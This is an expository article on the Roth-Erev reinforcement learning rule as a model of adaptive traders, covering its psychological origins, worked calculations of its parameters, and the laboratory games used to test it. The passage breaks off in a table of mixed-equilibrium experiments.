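# Roth-Erev reinforcement learning as a model of adaptive market agents: origins, parameters and known limitations

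## What the Roth-Erev rule is and the ideas it came from

The Roth-Erev rule is a simple mathematical model of learning by trial and error, in which an agent chooses an action more often the more reward that action has brought. Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed it in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995) to explain how people's choices change as they gain experience in laboratory games. Economists later used it for the simulated buyers and sellers in computer models of markets.

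A seller following the Roth-Erev rule names a price every morning. Each evening she learns her profit for the day, but not what her rivals charged or what another price would have earned. She keeps a score for every price she might name and adds the day's profit to the score of the price she used. The next morning she picks a price at random, with odds proportional to the scores, so a price with twice the score of another is twice as likely to be picked. Prices that have earned good profits come up more often, which gives them more chances to add to their scores. Over some weeks she drifts towards these prices without working out why they were profitable.

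In Roth and Erev's model, an agent keeps a running number for each action, called its propensity. The basic rule is to add each payoff to the propensity of the chosen action and to choose actions with probability proportional to their propensities. Roth and Erev also tried versions in which old payoffs fade or part of a payoff goes to actions similar to the chosen one. Most market models use rules derived from these versions.

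### The puzzle about games

In economics, a game is any situation in which a person's earnings, called her payoff, depend on what other people do as well as her own choice. A strategy is a complete plan of what she will do in each circumstance that might come up.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Sometimes it requires a mixed strategy, meaning a choice made at random with fixed odds. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. An opponent can exploit a predictable player, so in equilibrium both choose at random with equal odds.

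Some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. In the ultimatum game, one player demands a share of a sum of money, and the other accepts what is left or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 10, demands can range from 1 to 9, and the second player plans to refuse any demand above 5. The first player can then do no better than demand 5, and the second cannot gain by changing her plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the first player did demand 9, refusing would cost the second player 1 and gain her nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it must remain a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. In this game, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for the first player to demand 9 and the second to accept.

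The definition of an equilibrium does not explain how people would reach it. Roth and Erev had data on three games in which the subgame-perfect equilibrium gives almost everything to one player. With practice, people approached the equilibrium in two of the games but stayed far from it in the ultimatum game. Equilibrium theory alone has trouble explaining that difference, and Roth and Erev wanted to see how much of it a very simple learning rule could reproduce.

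### The law of effect and the power law of practice

The idea that success makes an action more likely to be repeated comes from animal psychology. Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat clawed a loop or pressed a lever, and he timed each escape. One cat took 160 seconds on its first attempt, 15 on its fifth, and between 5 and 10 on the last eight of its 24 attempts. Thorndike published the experiments in June 1898 as *Animal Intelligence*, which Clark (2019) describes as a search for the origins of human mental faculties in other animals.

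Thorndike's law of effect, as he later worded it, states that responses that bring satisfaction become more likely when the same situation recurs, and responses that bring discomfort become less likely. The basic Roth-Erev rule keeps only the first part. With payoffs of zero or more, propensities never decrease, so the probability of choosing a bad price falls only because the propensities for other prices grow.

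The cat's times also follow a typical pattern, falling steeply at first and then staying nearly flat for a long stretch. Psychologists call this the power law of practice, and Roth and Erev trace it back at least to work by Blackburn in 1936. Its usual form is T = aP^(−b), where T is the time a task takes after P attempts and a and b are constants. If b is 0.5, the fourth attempt takes half as long as the first, and the time does not halve again until the sixteenth.

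The basic rule produces a curve of this kind without further assumptions because propensities accumulate, so each new payoff is a smaller part of the total. A profit of 10 shifts the seller's odds a lot when her propensities sum to 40, but hardly at all when they sum to 4,000.

### Earlier models of the same idea

Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, had already expressed the law of effect mathematically. In their model, each event directly changes the probabilities of two alternatives through a linear formula, without using propensities. They applied it to rats in a T-shaped maze, dogs in avoidance training and people choosing between two options. Economists usually cite the book that followed in 1955.

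Learning slows with experience under the Roth-Erev rule but not under Bush and Mosteller's model, where the size of a change depends only on the current probabilities. In their model, a person who chooses an option 30 per cent of the time reacts to a reward in the same way whether she has ten trials behind her or ten thousand. Under the Roth-Erev rule, the reward would barely change her probabilities after ten thousand trials. Roth and Erev point out that when the best action varies by chance from one trial to the next, Bush and Mosteller's learner can never settle on a single action, while theirs can. The drawback is that an experienced agent responds slowly if conditions do change, though the forgetting in later versions limits how slow she can become.

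Strictly, income slows the learner, since the passage of time has no effect on the propensities. *Stochastic collusion and the power law of learning* (2002), which treats both models as special cases of a more general one, identifies a hidden assumption in Roth and Erev's version, that learning weakens with success and intensifies with failure. A seller who has earned nothing for a month learns as readily as she did at the start of it. This matters in markets because some traders earn far more than others and so, under this rule, stop learning sooner.

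In biology, Harley had proposed nearly the same formula in 1981, calling it the relative payoff sum rule. Perepelitsa's *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (2019) describes it and compares it with Roth and Erev's rule. An animal keeps a record of the rewards each behaviour has brought, and picks each behaviour with a probability equal to its share of the total. Each record also decays a little every round towards a default level, which might represent an inherited preference. Without the decay, this is the basic Roth-Erev rule. Harley meant his rule as an approximation of evolution, in which a behaviour that brings above-average rewards spreads through a population.

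Perepelitsa also analysed large populations of such learners, using an approximation that holds when there are many agents, many rounds and small payoffs. In two-action games where each player does best by choosing the action the other does not, and with no decay, the population's average behaviour converges to the mixed equilibrium, but individuals generally keep choosing actions with different probabilities. Once the average reaches equilibrium, both actions yield the same average payoff, so agents' experience gives them no reason to change. A market modeller who sees the right average price in such a simulation therefore cannot infer that each agent has learned the equilibrium.

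The rule's proportional choice resembles Richard Herrnstein's matching law, which says that an animal that gets 70 per cent of its rewards from one of two levers gives that lever about 70 per cent of its presses. In the basic Roth-Erev rule, an action's chance of selection is likewise its share of accumulated payoff, apart from the effect of starting propensities.

Animals typically come close to exact matching but fall a little short of it. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a typical sensitivity of about 0.8 in nonhuman animals, where 1 would be exact matching. At 0.8, with no other bias, a ten-to-one ratio of rewards produces about a six-to-one ratio of responses. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* notes that exact matching appears consistently in tasks where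 a reward, once due, stays at an option until the animal collects it. In such tasks, it makes sense to visit the poorer option occasionally. Profits do not usually accumulate at a price that a seller has neglected, so the matching law supports using the rule in markets less than the resemblance between the two suggests.

The closest predecessor in economics is the work of Brian Arthur. In *Designing economic agents that act like human agents* (1991), he asked whether an algorithm could mimic a person facing a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options with unknown odds of reward. His agents add each payoff to the "strength" of the chosen action and choose in proportion to strengths, as in the basic rule. They then rescale all the strengths to keep the total constant, so their learning never slows.

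Arthur tuned the model to Laval Robillard's 1952–53 experiment, in which people chose between two options. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, reports that the model matched their choices rather well regardless of the payoffs. Arthur (1993), in *On Designing Economic Agents That Behave Like Human Agents*, suggested replacing the perfectly rational agents in standard economic models with agents like these.

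### What Roth and Erev asked of a learning model

Arthur's subjects faced a machine with fixed odds, whereas Roth and Erev studied several people learning at the same time, each part of the others' environment. They set out in advance the conditions an acceptable model would have to satisfy.

Roth and Erev required the rule to agree with robust psychological findings about human and animal learning, chiefly the law of effect and the power law of practice. They also required it to use only information the players could observe. In the ultimatum game, a player whose demand is refused does not find out which smaller demand would have succeeded. The second requirement rules out fictitious play, a standard model in which players see one another's complete strategies.

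Experimental records contain choices and payoffs but not beliefs, so Roth and Erev chose not to give each individual unobservable parameters in their model. They also required the model to be simple, though they admitted that this criterion was harder to make precise.

These demands are sensible, but they do not make the rule a full description of how a player thinks. Roth and Erev accept that beliefs may play a part in behaviour, even an essential one. They bet that a model without beliefs could still track people's choices over time.

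### Reacting and looking ahead

The Roth-Erev rule leaves out beliefs, which makes it a reactive rather than an anticipatory learning model. *Notes on Learning* (Tesfatsion, 2024), a set of course notes on agent-based economics, draws this distinction. A reactive learner takes an action, sees the result, and becomes more or less inclined to take that action again. An anticipatory learner estimates how likely each possible outcome of each action is, then picks the action with the best expected result. In belief learning, a common form of anticipatory learning, a player forecasts what others will do from their past actions and responds to the forecast.

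Suppose our seller's main rival closes down. She could raise her price the next morning if she looked ahead, but under the Roth-Erev rule she keeps drawing prices with the old odds until she happens to draw some high ones, those earn more, and the odds shift.

An agent who looks ahead faces two problems, though. It may be worth giving up some profit today to learn more about the odds, but it is hard to say how much. And when all traders try to forecast one another, each must also allow for the others' forecasts of her, and this reasoning has no obvious place to stop. An agent who only reacts to her own payoffs faces neither problem.

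### Why market modellers took it up

Many of the simulated markets that use the rule are double auctions, like stock exchanges. Buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever one side accepts the other's offer. The benchmark for judging such a market is the competitive price, at which the quantity buyers want equals the quantity sellers offer. It is found where the buyers' valuations, ranked from highest to lowest, cross the sellers' costs, ranked from lowest to highest.

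Duffy illustrates this with an experiment that Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one unit, and supply and demand crossed at a price of $2.00 and a quantity of six units. Participants knew only their own valuation or cost. All five trades in the first period were below $2.00, starting at $1.70 and $1.80, but prices and quantities approached the competitive values over the next four periods. Modellers ask what sort of trader would produce the same result with so little information.

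In an agent-based market model, the modeller gives each simulated trader a simple rule of behaviour, lets the traders trade over many rounds, and observes the resulting prices and profits. A conventional theorist would instead solve equations for the equilibrium. Agent-based modellers keep the rules simple on principle, because they want the outcome to come from the traders' interaction and not from elaborate assumptions about each trader.

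The Roth-Erev rule suits models of market traders well because a trader needs a list of possible prices and a record of her own profits, but no information about anyone else. As Duffy observes of reinforcement learning generally, she need not even recognise that she is in a market. A real bidder who sees little beyond her own results is in a similar position. Tesfatsion accordingly presents the rule among the methods that modellers use for simulated traders.

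The rule also had experimental support. Duffy complains that the rules in agent-based models are seldom based on specific evidence of how individuals behave, and he recommends simple rules that compare well with people's behavior in the laboratory. By 1998 Roth and Erev had compared their rule with human choices across a range of experimental games, and in repeated games with a mixed equilibrium it had predicted those choices better than the equilibrium did.

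## Computing the rule step by step

The rule first gives every action a starting propensity. Each round then has four steps: convert the propensities into probabilities, draw an action, collect the payoff, and update the propensities. Versions of the rule differ mainly in the update.

Each step uses the same example. A seller has a unit that costs her 10, and each morning she can ask 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20 for it, so the number of actions, K, is 5. She earns between 2 and 10 from a sale and nothing on a day without a buyer.

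### The basic rule

Let q_k stand for the propensity of price k, and suppose for now that all five propensities start at 9. The probability of asking price k is its share of the total:

p_k = q_k / (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_K)

The total is 45, so each price has a probability of 0.20. To choose a price, a program picks a random number between 0 and 45 and checks which price's range it falls in. The range from 0 to 9 belongs to 12, the range from 9 to 18 belongs to 14, and so on. If the random number is 20.3, she asks 16.

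Suppose she sells at 16, for a profit R of 6. The basic rule changes only the propensity of the price she used:

q_k becomes q_k + R for the chosen price

q_j stays as it was for every other price

The propensity for asking 16 rises to 15 and the others stay at 9, for a total of 51. The probability of asking 16 is now 15/51, or 0.294, and each other price has a probability of 0.176. A second sale at 16 would raise its probability to 0.368, an increase of 0.074, compared with 0.094 after the first sale.

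### The three additions of 1995

Roth and Erev also tried three changes to this rule. The first is a cutoff of 0.01. When an action's probability falls below it, the program sets both the probability and the propensity to zero, and the action is never chosen again. This keeps the model's predictions from depending on events too rare for any experiment to record, and it stops rounding errors from building up.

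A cutoff can remove better actions while a mediocre one survives by luck. If the seller happens to make 143 sales at 16 and none at any other price, her propensities total 903. The other four propensities, still at 9, are each just under 1 per cent of that total, so the cutoff removes those prices and she asks 16 for ever, even if buyers would have paid 18. The cutoff also needs adjusting to the number of prices, because with more than 100 equally likely prices, each starts with a probability below 0.01.

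The second change is local experimentation. The chosen action receives only a share 1 − e of the payoff, and its two neighbours split the rest. Roth and Erev used values of 0.05 and 0.1 for e. They meant this to capture what psychologists call generalization, in which rewarding one choice also strengthens similar ones. With e at 0.20, the seller's profit of 6 adds 4.8 to the propensity for the price 16, 0.6 each to those for 14 and 18, and nothing to those for 12 and 20.

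A price at either end of the list has only one neighbour, so the programmer has to decide where the missing neighbour's share goes. Roth and Erev added it to the chosen action. If the seller sells at 20 for a profit of 10, the propensity of 20 gains 9 and that of 18 gains 1. They noted that this gave their ultimatum game a slight bias towards the highest demand, too weak to bring play to the equilibrium. Tesfatsion's written version of the local rule has no such provision, so the same sale adds 8 to the propensity of 20 and 1 to that of 18, and the remaining 1 is not added to any propensity.

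The third change, gradual forgetting, multiplies every propensity by 1 − r at the end of each round. Roth and Erev set r at 0.001 and used it only together with local experimentation. The multiplication doesn't change that round's probabilities, because it shrinks all the propensities in proportion, but it limits how far their total can grow. If an agent earns an average payoff of 5 per round, her total climbs towards about 5,000, where forgetting removes as much each round as payoffs add. From then on, new payoffs keep roughly the same influence.

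The 1995 rule adds the payoff and then shrinks the propensity, so a new payoff immediately loses a little of its value. The 1998 rule shrinks the old propensity first and then adds the full payoff. The difference is negligible at r = 0.001. At r = 0.10 with no experimentation, the seller's 16 has a probability of 0.294 after her first sale under the 1995 order and 0.303 under the 1998 order.

### The three-parameter rule

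Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, started from a version whose single free parameter was the strength of the starting propensities. They found that adding forgetting and experimentation improved its predictions. Nicolaisen, Petrov and Tesfatsion (2000), in *Market Power and Efficiency in a Computational Electricity Market*, wrote the resulting rule out for traders who choose prices:

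q_k becomes (1 − r) q_k + (1 − e) R for the chosen price

q_j becomes (1 − r) q_j + e R / (K − 1) for every other price

Experimentation here is global, so all the unchosen prices share e times the payoff equally, however far they are from the chosen one. The seller uses r = 0.10 and e = 0.20, the values that Bereby-Meyer and Erev (1998), in *On Learning To Become a Successful Loser*, give as the best fit to Erev and Roth's data.

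After the sale at 16, the propensity for 16 becomes 0.9 × 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 12.9. The propensity for each other price becomes 0.9 × 9 + 0.2 × 6/4 = 8.4. The total is 46.5, so she asks 16 with probability 0.277 and each other price with probability 0.181. She is slightly less likely to ask 16 than under the basic rule, because a fifth of the profit was credited to the other four prices.

If she asks 20 the next day and nobody buys, R is zero and all five propensities shrink by a tenth, so the probabilities do not change. This weakness matters in markets and led to the modified rule.

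In pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

```
for every price k:
    q[k] = s1 * X / K

repeat for each round:
    total = sum of all q[k]
    draw price c, where price k has probability q[k] / total
    R = profit earned by asking c
    for every price k:
        if k is c:
            q[k] = (1 - r) * q[k] + (1 - e) * R
        else:
            q[k] = (1 - r) * q[k] + e * R / (K - 1)
```

Checking the sum of the new propensities catches most programming mistakes. The shares of the payoff add up to R, so this sum must equal (1 − r) times the old sum plus R. For the seller, that is 0.9 × 45 + 6 = 46.5.

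At e = (K − 1)/K, which is 0.8 for five prices, the chosen price and every other price receive the same credit, and Nicolaisen and colleagues point out that learning then stops. Above 0.8, a sale would make the seller less likely to choose that price again.

In Tesfatsion's account of the 1998 rule, the global form of experimentation is for actions with no natural order, and the local form is for actions that can be ordered by similarity. Prices can be ordered this way, so the local form may suit traders better. Under it, the seller's propensities after the sale would be 12.9 for 16, 8.7 for 14 and 18, and 8.1 for 12 and 20. The difference between the two forms is tiny after one sale but grows with repetition. A seller who does well at 16 is more likely to try 14 or 18 than 12 under the local form, but equally likely to try any of the three under the global form.

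Published versions also differ in ways that their names don't show. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2002) uses two-action games and splits the experimentation share over both actions, including the chosen one. With ε at 0.2, the chosen action gets 90 per cent of the payoff in this version and 80 per cent in Bereby-Meyer and Erev's. Copying ε from one version to the other would therefore halve or double the amount of experimentation. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) attributes its learning rule to Roth and Erev but uses forgetting without any experimentation. Under that version, the seller's probability of choosing 16 after the first sale would be 0.303.

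### Starting propensities and units of payoff

The starting propensities do two separate jobs. Their ratios fix the odds of the first choice, and their sum determines how far the first payoffs can shift those odds. In 1995 Roth and Erev estimated the ratios from what players did at the beginning of each experiment. The 1998 rule makes all the starting propensities equal and sets each one to

q_k(1) = s(1) X / K

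where X is the agent's average payoff and s(1) is the initial strength. The starting total is then s(1) × X, so an initial strength of 9 is like nine rounds of average income already spread evenly over the prices. For the seller, X is 5, a little under the 6 she would average if she picked prices at random and every one found a buyer. Each propensity therefore starts at 9 × 5/5 = 9, the figure used so far.

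In laboratory games, X can be calculated from the payoff table, but a trader in a market has no such table. Bereby-Meyer and Erev assume that players know their average and smallest payoffs, or learn them in the first few trials. This assumption is hard to reconcile with an agent who knows only her own results. In practice, the modeller has to estimate X before the simulation starts, and a poor estimate changes the pace of early learning.

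The table repeats the seller's first sale at 16 with other starting points and other payoffs, keeping r at 0.10 and e at 0.20.

| Case | Starting propensity | 16 after the sale | Each other price after the sale | Probability of 16 | Probability of each other price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s(1) = 9, X = 5, profit 6 | 9 | 12.9 | 8.4 | 0.277 | 0.181 |
| s(1) = 1, X = 5, profit 6 | 1 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 0.543 | 0.114 |
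| s(1) = 9, X = 5, profit 18 | 9 | 22.5 | 9.0 | 0.385 | 0.154 |
| s(1) = 9, X = 15, profit 18 | 27 | 38.7 | 25.2 | 0.277 | 0.181 |

With the weaker start of s(1) = 1, a single sale at 16 makes her choose that price more than half the time. She learns quickly but hastily, since one lucky sale at 12 would have a similar effect.

The third row triples every payoff but leaves X unchanged, as happens if a programmer switches to a currency worth a third as much and forgets to recalculate X. The market is the same, but the seller now reacts more strongly to the same sale, exactly as if her initial strength had dropped from 9 to 3. Tesfatsion therefore warns that the rule depends on the units of measurement. Recalculating X, as in the last row, removes the problem. A modeller who sets starting propensities directly, without X, has to change them by hand whenever the units change.

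The effect of the starting propensities wears off if r is well above zero. At r = 0.10, only 12 per cent of their value survives after 20 rounds. This may help to explain why, as Nicolaisen and colleagues report from Erev and Roth's work, the rule fitted the data well for any s(1) up to 1,000, with r below 0.20 and e between 0.02 and 0.30. A strength of 1,000 would give the seller a starting total of 5,000, so her first sale would have little effect. But after 100 rounds at r = 0.10, that 5,000 would have shrunk to 0.13, and Erev and Roth studied games of 100 rounds or more. In a market simulation with a much smaller r, the choice of s(1) matters for far longer.

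The symbols S(1) and s(1) are also easy to confuse. In Roth and Erev's 1995 paper, S(1) is the sum of the starting propensities, regardless of the payoffs, and is set at 10. In their 1998 paper, s(1) is that sum divided by the average payoff. If someone building the seller mistook 9 for the sum, each propensity would start at 1.8, and the seller's first sale would raise the probability of 16 to 0.455 instead of 0.277. Capitalization doesn't reliably distinguish the two versions, because Bereby-Meyer and Erev, as well as Shachat and Swarthout, write S(1) for the 1998 one. The safest way to tell them apart is to check whether the formula includes X or some other average payoff.

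Roth and Erev also briefly tried a sum of 100 instead of 10 and found somewhat slower learning at the beginning but no other difference. Their payoffs were on the order of 10, so even the larger sum was a fairly modest strength by the 1998 definition.

### Payoffs below zero

A loss can make the three-parameter rule produce a meaningless negative probability. If the seller asked 16 on the first day and lost 12, that price would get a propensity of 8.1 − 9.6 = −1.5 and a probability of about −0.05.

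Erev and Roth avoided negative reinforcement by subtracting the smallest payoff possible in the game from each payoff, so that the worst outcome counts as zero and every better one is positive. Suppose the seller has to pay 3 a day for her stall. Her payoff is now −3 if the unit goes unsold, and 3 instead of 6 if it sells at 16. Subtracting the smallest possible payoff, −3, turns these results back into 0 and 6, so she learns exactly as she did without the fee. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change how such an agent learns, although it does affect people.

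Subtracting the smallest payoff works less well when the worst outcome is rare and severe. If the seller faces a small chance of a penalty that would leave her with a loss of 20, the smallest payoff is −20, so a sale at 16 counts as 26 and a day without a sale counts as 20. Her average reinforcement rises from 5 to about 25, which puts her starting propensities at 45. A sale on the first day then raises the probability of choosing 16 from 0.20 to 0.268, and a failure to sell raises it to 0.254. The two outcomes now have nearly the same effect on her choices, even if she never incurs the penalty.

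X has to be calculated from the adjusted payoffs, as in that calculation. Bereby-Meyer and Erev define the initial strength relative to average reinforcement after the subtraction. Shachat and Swarthout subtract the minimum in the update but use the average of the absolute payoffs for the initial strength. The two methods give the same result when the smallest payoff is zero. In the penalty example, an initial strength based on her ordinary average profit of 5 would be about a fifth of the correct value.

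Later versions measure payoffs against a standard that moves with experience. *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs* (Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 1999) uses a weighted average of past payoffs as the standard, so a disappointing profit can count as a loss. A tiny positive floor replaces any propensity that would otherwise fall to zero or below. Many other researchers leave the payoffs alone and change the choice step, making the probability of action k proportional to exp(λq_k), where λ sets how sharply the agent favours high propensities. This is positive for any q_k, so losses need no special treatment, but choices then depend on the differences between propensities rather than their ratios.

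## The laboratory games behind the rule

Most of the evidence for the rule comes from two studies. In 1995, Roth and Erev compared several versions of it with how people played three games over ten rounds each. In 1998, Erev and Roth compared it with the results of every long experiment they could find on games whose only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Neither study included a market with several buyers and several sellers, though one of the 1995 games had nine buyers bidding for one object.

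### Three games that favour one player

Roth and Erev took their data from two papers that Roth published with other co-authors in 1991 and 1992. People in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States played the ultimatum game over 1,000 tokens, which they could divide in steps of 5. In equilibrium, the proposer demands 995 or 1,000. Each person played ten rounds in the same role, against a different opponent each time, and learned only the outcomes of their own negotiations.

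In the market game, which ran in the same four countries, buyers (nine in most sessions) each offered a price for one object worth 1,000 tokens to any buyer and nothing to the seller. The seller could accept or refuse the highest offer, and a lottery settled ties. The winning buyer earned 1,000 minus the price, and the others earned nothing. Everyone learned the price. A buyer who offers 900 loses to one who offers 905, so competition pushes the equilibrium price up to 995 or 1,000.

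In the best-shot game, one player decides how many units of a public good to provide, and a second player sees that number before choosing her own. Both benefit only from the larger of the two amounts. The first unit is worth $1.00 to each player and each further unit is worth five cents less than the one before, while every unit costs its provider $0.82. If the first mover provides nothing, the responder does best to provide four units, because a fifth would be worth $0.80 to her but cost $0.82. She earns $0.42, and the first mover earns $3.70. If the first mover provides anything, the responder does best to provide nothing. In equilibrium, the first mover provides nothing and the responder provides four units.

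Opening offers in the market varied widely, but by round 10 the share of offers at the highest feasible prices ranged from almost 40 per cent to over 70 per cent, depending on the country. Two offers of 1,000 are enough for a market to be at equilibrium, and markets in all four countries reached equilibrium. In the best-shot game, an equilibrium outcome was the most common one by round 10. Players reached it faster when they knew that both had the same payoffs than when they knew only their own.

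In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the most common opening demand was 500 in every country. In round 10 it was still 500 in Slovenia and the United States, but it had risen to 600 in Israel, and demands in Japan clustered at 550 and 600. Proposers did not begin to approach 995 in any country, and the countries seemed to become less alike with experience.

### Turning the games into simulations

To simulate a game, Roth and Erev needed a starting propensity for every strategy. The experiments produced too few observations to estimate one for each of about 200 possible demands, so they simplified the games. In the small ultimatum game, the proposer demands a whole number from 1 to 9 and the responder chooses the largest demand she will accept. The small market game has eleven prices, from 0.25 to 9.75, and leaves out the seller, because no seller in the experiments had refused an offer. The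 small best-shot game allows contributions of 0, 2 or 4, and a responder has 27 strategies, one for each combination of replies to those three amounts.

Roth and Erev estimated the starting propensities from the first two rounds of play. For proposers, they used the share of people who had made each demand. Israeli proposers made 60 demands in those rounds, 17 of which rounded to 6, so a demand of 6 started with probability 0.28.

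Responders' limits were harder to estimate, because a refusal shows only that the demand was above the responder's limit. Israeli responders refused 3 of the 39 demands of 5 or 6 (8 per cent) and 3 of the 7 demands of 7 (43 per cent). Roth and Erev took the difference, 35 per cent, as the share of responders whose limit was 6. They pooled 5 and 6 because people had refused 6 slightly less often than 5, which cannot happen if everyone has a fixed limit.

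These estimates rest on little data for high demands. American proposers made only six demands of 7 or more in the first two rounds, and responders refused three of them, so Roth and Erev set the refusal rate at 0.50 for demands of 7, 8 and 9. The simulated American responders therefore started with equal propensities to accept and refuse a demand of 9.

### What the games produce from random starts

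Before using these estimates, Roth and Erev ran each game from random starting propensities to see what the game's structure alone would produce. The market runs quickly reached the highest price. In the best-shot game, the median probability that the first mover provided nothing was above 0.9 by round 300.

In the ultimatum game, the results depended on the version of the rule and on where each run started. The table shows the state of 100 runs at round 100,000, first with the cutoff of 0.01 and then with both local experimentation (e = 0.05) and forgetting (r = 0.001).

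| Demand | Cutoff: runs that had settled on it | Cutoff: runs in which it was commonest | Experimentation and forgetting: runs in which it was commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (equilibrium) | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 | 17 | 80 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | 23 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 100 | 100 |

Only 35 of the cutoff runs had settled on a single demand by then, and 3 of those were at the equilibrium demand of 9. Some had settled on outcomes that were not Nash equilibria. In one run, the demand of 8 had already disappeared from the proposer's list, so the proposer ended up always demanding 6, though the responder would very probably have accepted 8.

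With experimentation and forgetting, demands kept changing during the runs. In 80 runs, the most common demand at round 100,000 was 8, and when Roth and Erev continued five runs to a million rounds, all five reached 9. Local experimentation without forgetting left demands about as scattered as the cutoff did.

Demands rise slowly because a refusal costs the proposer more than the responder. A responder who refuses a demand of 9 gives up 1, while the proposer gives up the 5 or 6 that a moderate demand would probably have brought. Proposers therefore abandon high demands before responders learn to accept them. Responders then have little chance to learn, because a demand of 5 earns them 5 whether they would accept a demand of 9 or refuse anything above 5.

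The 1995 market runs do not test the version of the rule used by simulated traders who see only their own profits. Since everyone saw the winning price, Roth and Erev divided the winner's profit equally among all ten simulated buyers and credited it to that price. If the winning bid was 8, for a profit of 2, every buyer added 0.2 to her propensity to bid 8, including the nine who had earned nothing. Only the highest bid in each round received credit, which drives the price upwards.

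### What the games produce from people's own starting points

Roth and Erev then started the simulations from the propensities they had estimated and rotated partners as in the experiments. The table gives the results for the ultimatum game with experimentation and forgetting, averaged over 100 runs. Tokens are divided by 100.

| Country | People: commonest demand, round 10 | Simulation: mean demand, round 10 | Simulation: mean demand, round 1,000 | Simulation: median round when the commonest demand moved from 5 to 6 |
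|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 6 | 5.49 | 5.95 | 4 |
| Japan | 5.5 and 6 | 5.16 | 5.53 | 626.5 |
| United States | 5 | 5.10 | 5.64 | 428.5 |
| Slovenia | 5 | 5.01 | 5.31 | over 1,000 |

The simulation separates Israel from Slovenia correctly and at about the right speed. It fits Japan less well, because Japanese proposers had moved up by round 10, while simulated ones typically took hundreds of rounds. The simplification hides part of this gap because Roth and Erev rounded halves down, counting a demand of 550 as 5.

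In the market game, simulated buyers moved toward bidding the top price, as people did, but more slowly. At round 10, a simulated buyer had a 38 per cent chance of bidding the top price when the simulation started from the Israeli data and an 8 per cent chance when it started from the American data. Among real buyers, the share ranged from almost 40 to over 70 per cent. By round 100, the simulated figures were between 67 and 77 per cent. Roth and Erev judged that the models tracked the data reasonably well in real time, which is fair for the direction of change but overstates how closely the models matched its speed.

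The effect of the starting propensities is clearest in the best-shot game. First movers who knew both players' payoffs initially provided nothing with a probability of 0.59, against 0.33 for those who knew only their own. From these starting points, the same rule gave probabilities of 0.78 and 0.52 at round 10, so the better-informed group remained more likely to provide nothing, as in the experiment. Roth and Erev suggest that what players know about a game may affect mainly their first choices, and that they adapt in similar ways afterwards.

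The simulated responders, however, learned more slowly than people did. When players knew only their own payoffs, the responders contributed four units in response to a contribution of zero just 18 per cent of the time at round 10. At that rate, the equilibrium outcome could not be the most common one in the simulation, although it was in the laboratory.

If knowledge enters through the first choices, giving a simulated trader equal initial propensities for every price leaves that knowledge out. Roth and Erev could take their players' opening behaviour from data, but most simulated markets have no such data. The ultimatum game simulations with random starts show how much the opening behaviour can matter.

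### Why Roth and Erev looked at the intermediate term

Roth and Erev argue that a learning model's "intermediate term" may matter more for predicting behaviour than where the model ends up as time goes to infinity, which is how theorists usually judge it. They loosely define the intermediate term as beginning when the learning curve flattens. In their simulations that happens within tens of rounds, and in the ultimatum game the intermediate term then lasts for thousands or even hundreds of thousands of rounds.

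Roth and Erev's main evidence is that versions of the rule with very different long-run limits behave alike over the number of rounds people actually play. For the Israeli ultimatum game, the cutoff version gives a mean demand of 5.47 at round 10, and the other two give 5.49. At round 100, the cutoff version gives 5.63 and the other two give 5.71. No experiment of ordinary length could distinguish these versions, even though one can freeze at a demand of 6 and another eventually moves to 9.

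Roth and Erev also doubt that real markets stay the same long enough for learning to reach its long-run limit. None of the annual labour markets whose history Roth had studied had gone more than fifty years without a change large enough to make it a different game, so participants had at most fifty rounds in which to learn. When the learning curve is nearly flat, influences that a model leaves out can outweigh the small changes it predicts. Roth and Erev compare this to a coastline, where slow erosion may matter less than volcanoes or sediment.

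The versions agree partly because the forgetting rate is so low. At a rate of 0.001, forgetting removes 1 per cent of a propensity over ten rounds and under 10 per cent over a hundred, so the version with forgetting could hardly have differed from the others that early. Agreement with a quite different learning model would be stronger evidence. Roth and Erev conjecture that such a model would agree, and they point out that Gale, Binmore and Samuelson had reached a similar conclusion about the ultimatum game with a model of evolution.

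The data also stop at round 10, so comparisons at round 100 or 1,000 are only between simulations. In Slovenia and the United States the most common demand stayed at 500, so a rule that predicted no learning would have matched it just as well. The market and best-shot games are the better test, because behaviour changed a great deal in them.

Still, the warning about limits is useful for market modellers. Nicolaisen and colleagues ran their simulated electricity market for 1,000 rounds in one test and 10,000 in another. If each round stood for an hour of trading, 10,000 rounds would take about fourteen months, and a real market's costs, capacity and competitors would probably change in that time. A price that simulated traders reach only after 10,000 rounds under fixed conditions may never appear in a real market.

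### Twelve games with a mixed equilibrium

To test the rule more strongly, with more and longer experiments, Erev and Roth collected every experiment they could find with at least 100 periods of play in a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and added one of their own. The older data came from Suppes and Atkinson (1960), Malcolm and Lieberman (1965), O'Neill (1987), Rapoport and Boebel (1992) and Ochs (1995).

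| Experimenters | Games | Actions per player | Pairs per game | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppes and Atkinson | 4 | 2 | 20 | 200 or 210 |
| Malcolm and Lieberman | 1 | 2 | 9 | 200 |
| O'Neill | 1 | 4 | 25 | 105 |
| Rapoport and Boebel | 2 | 5 | 10 | 120 |
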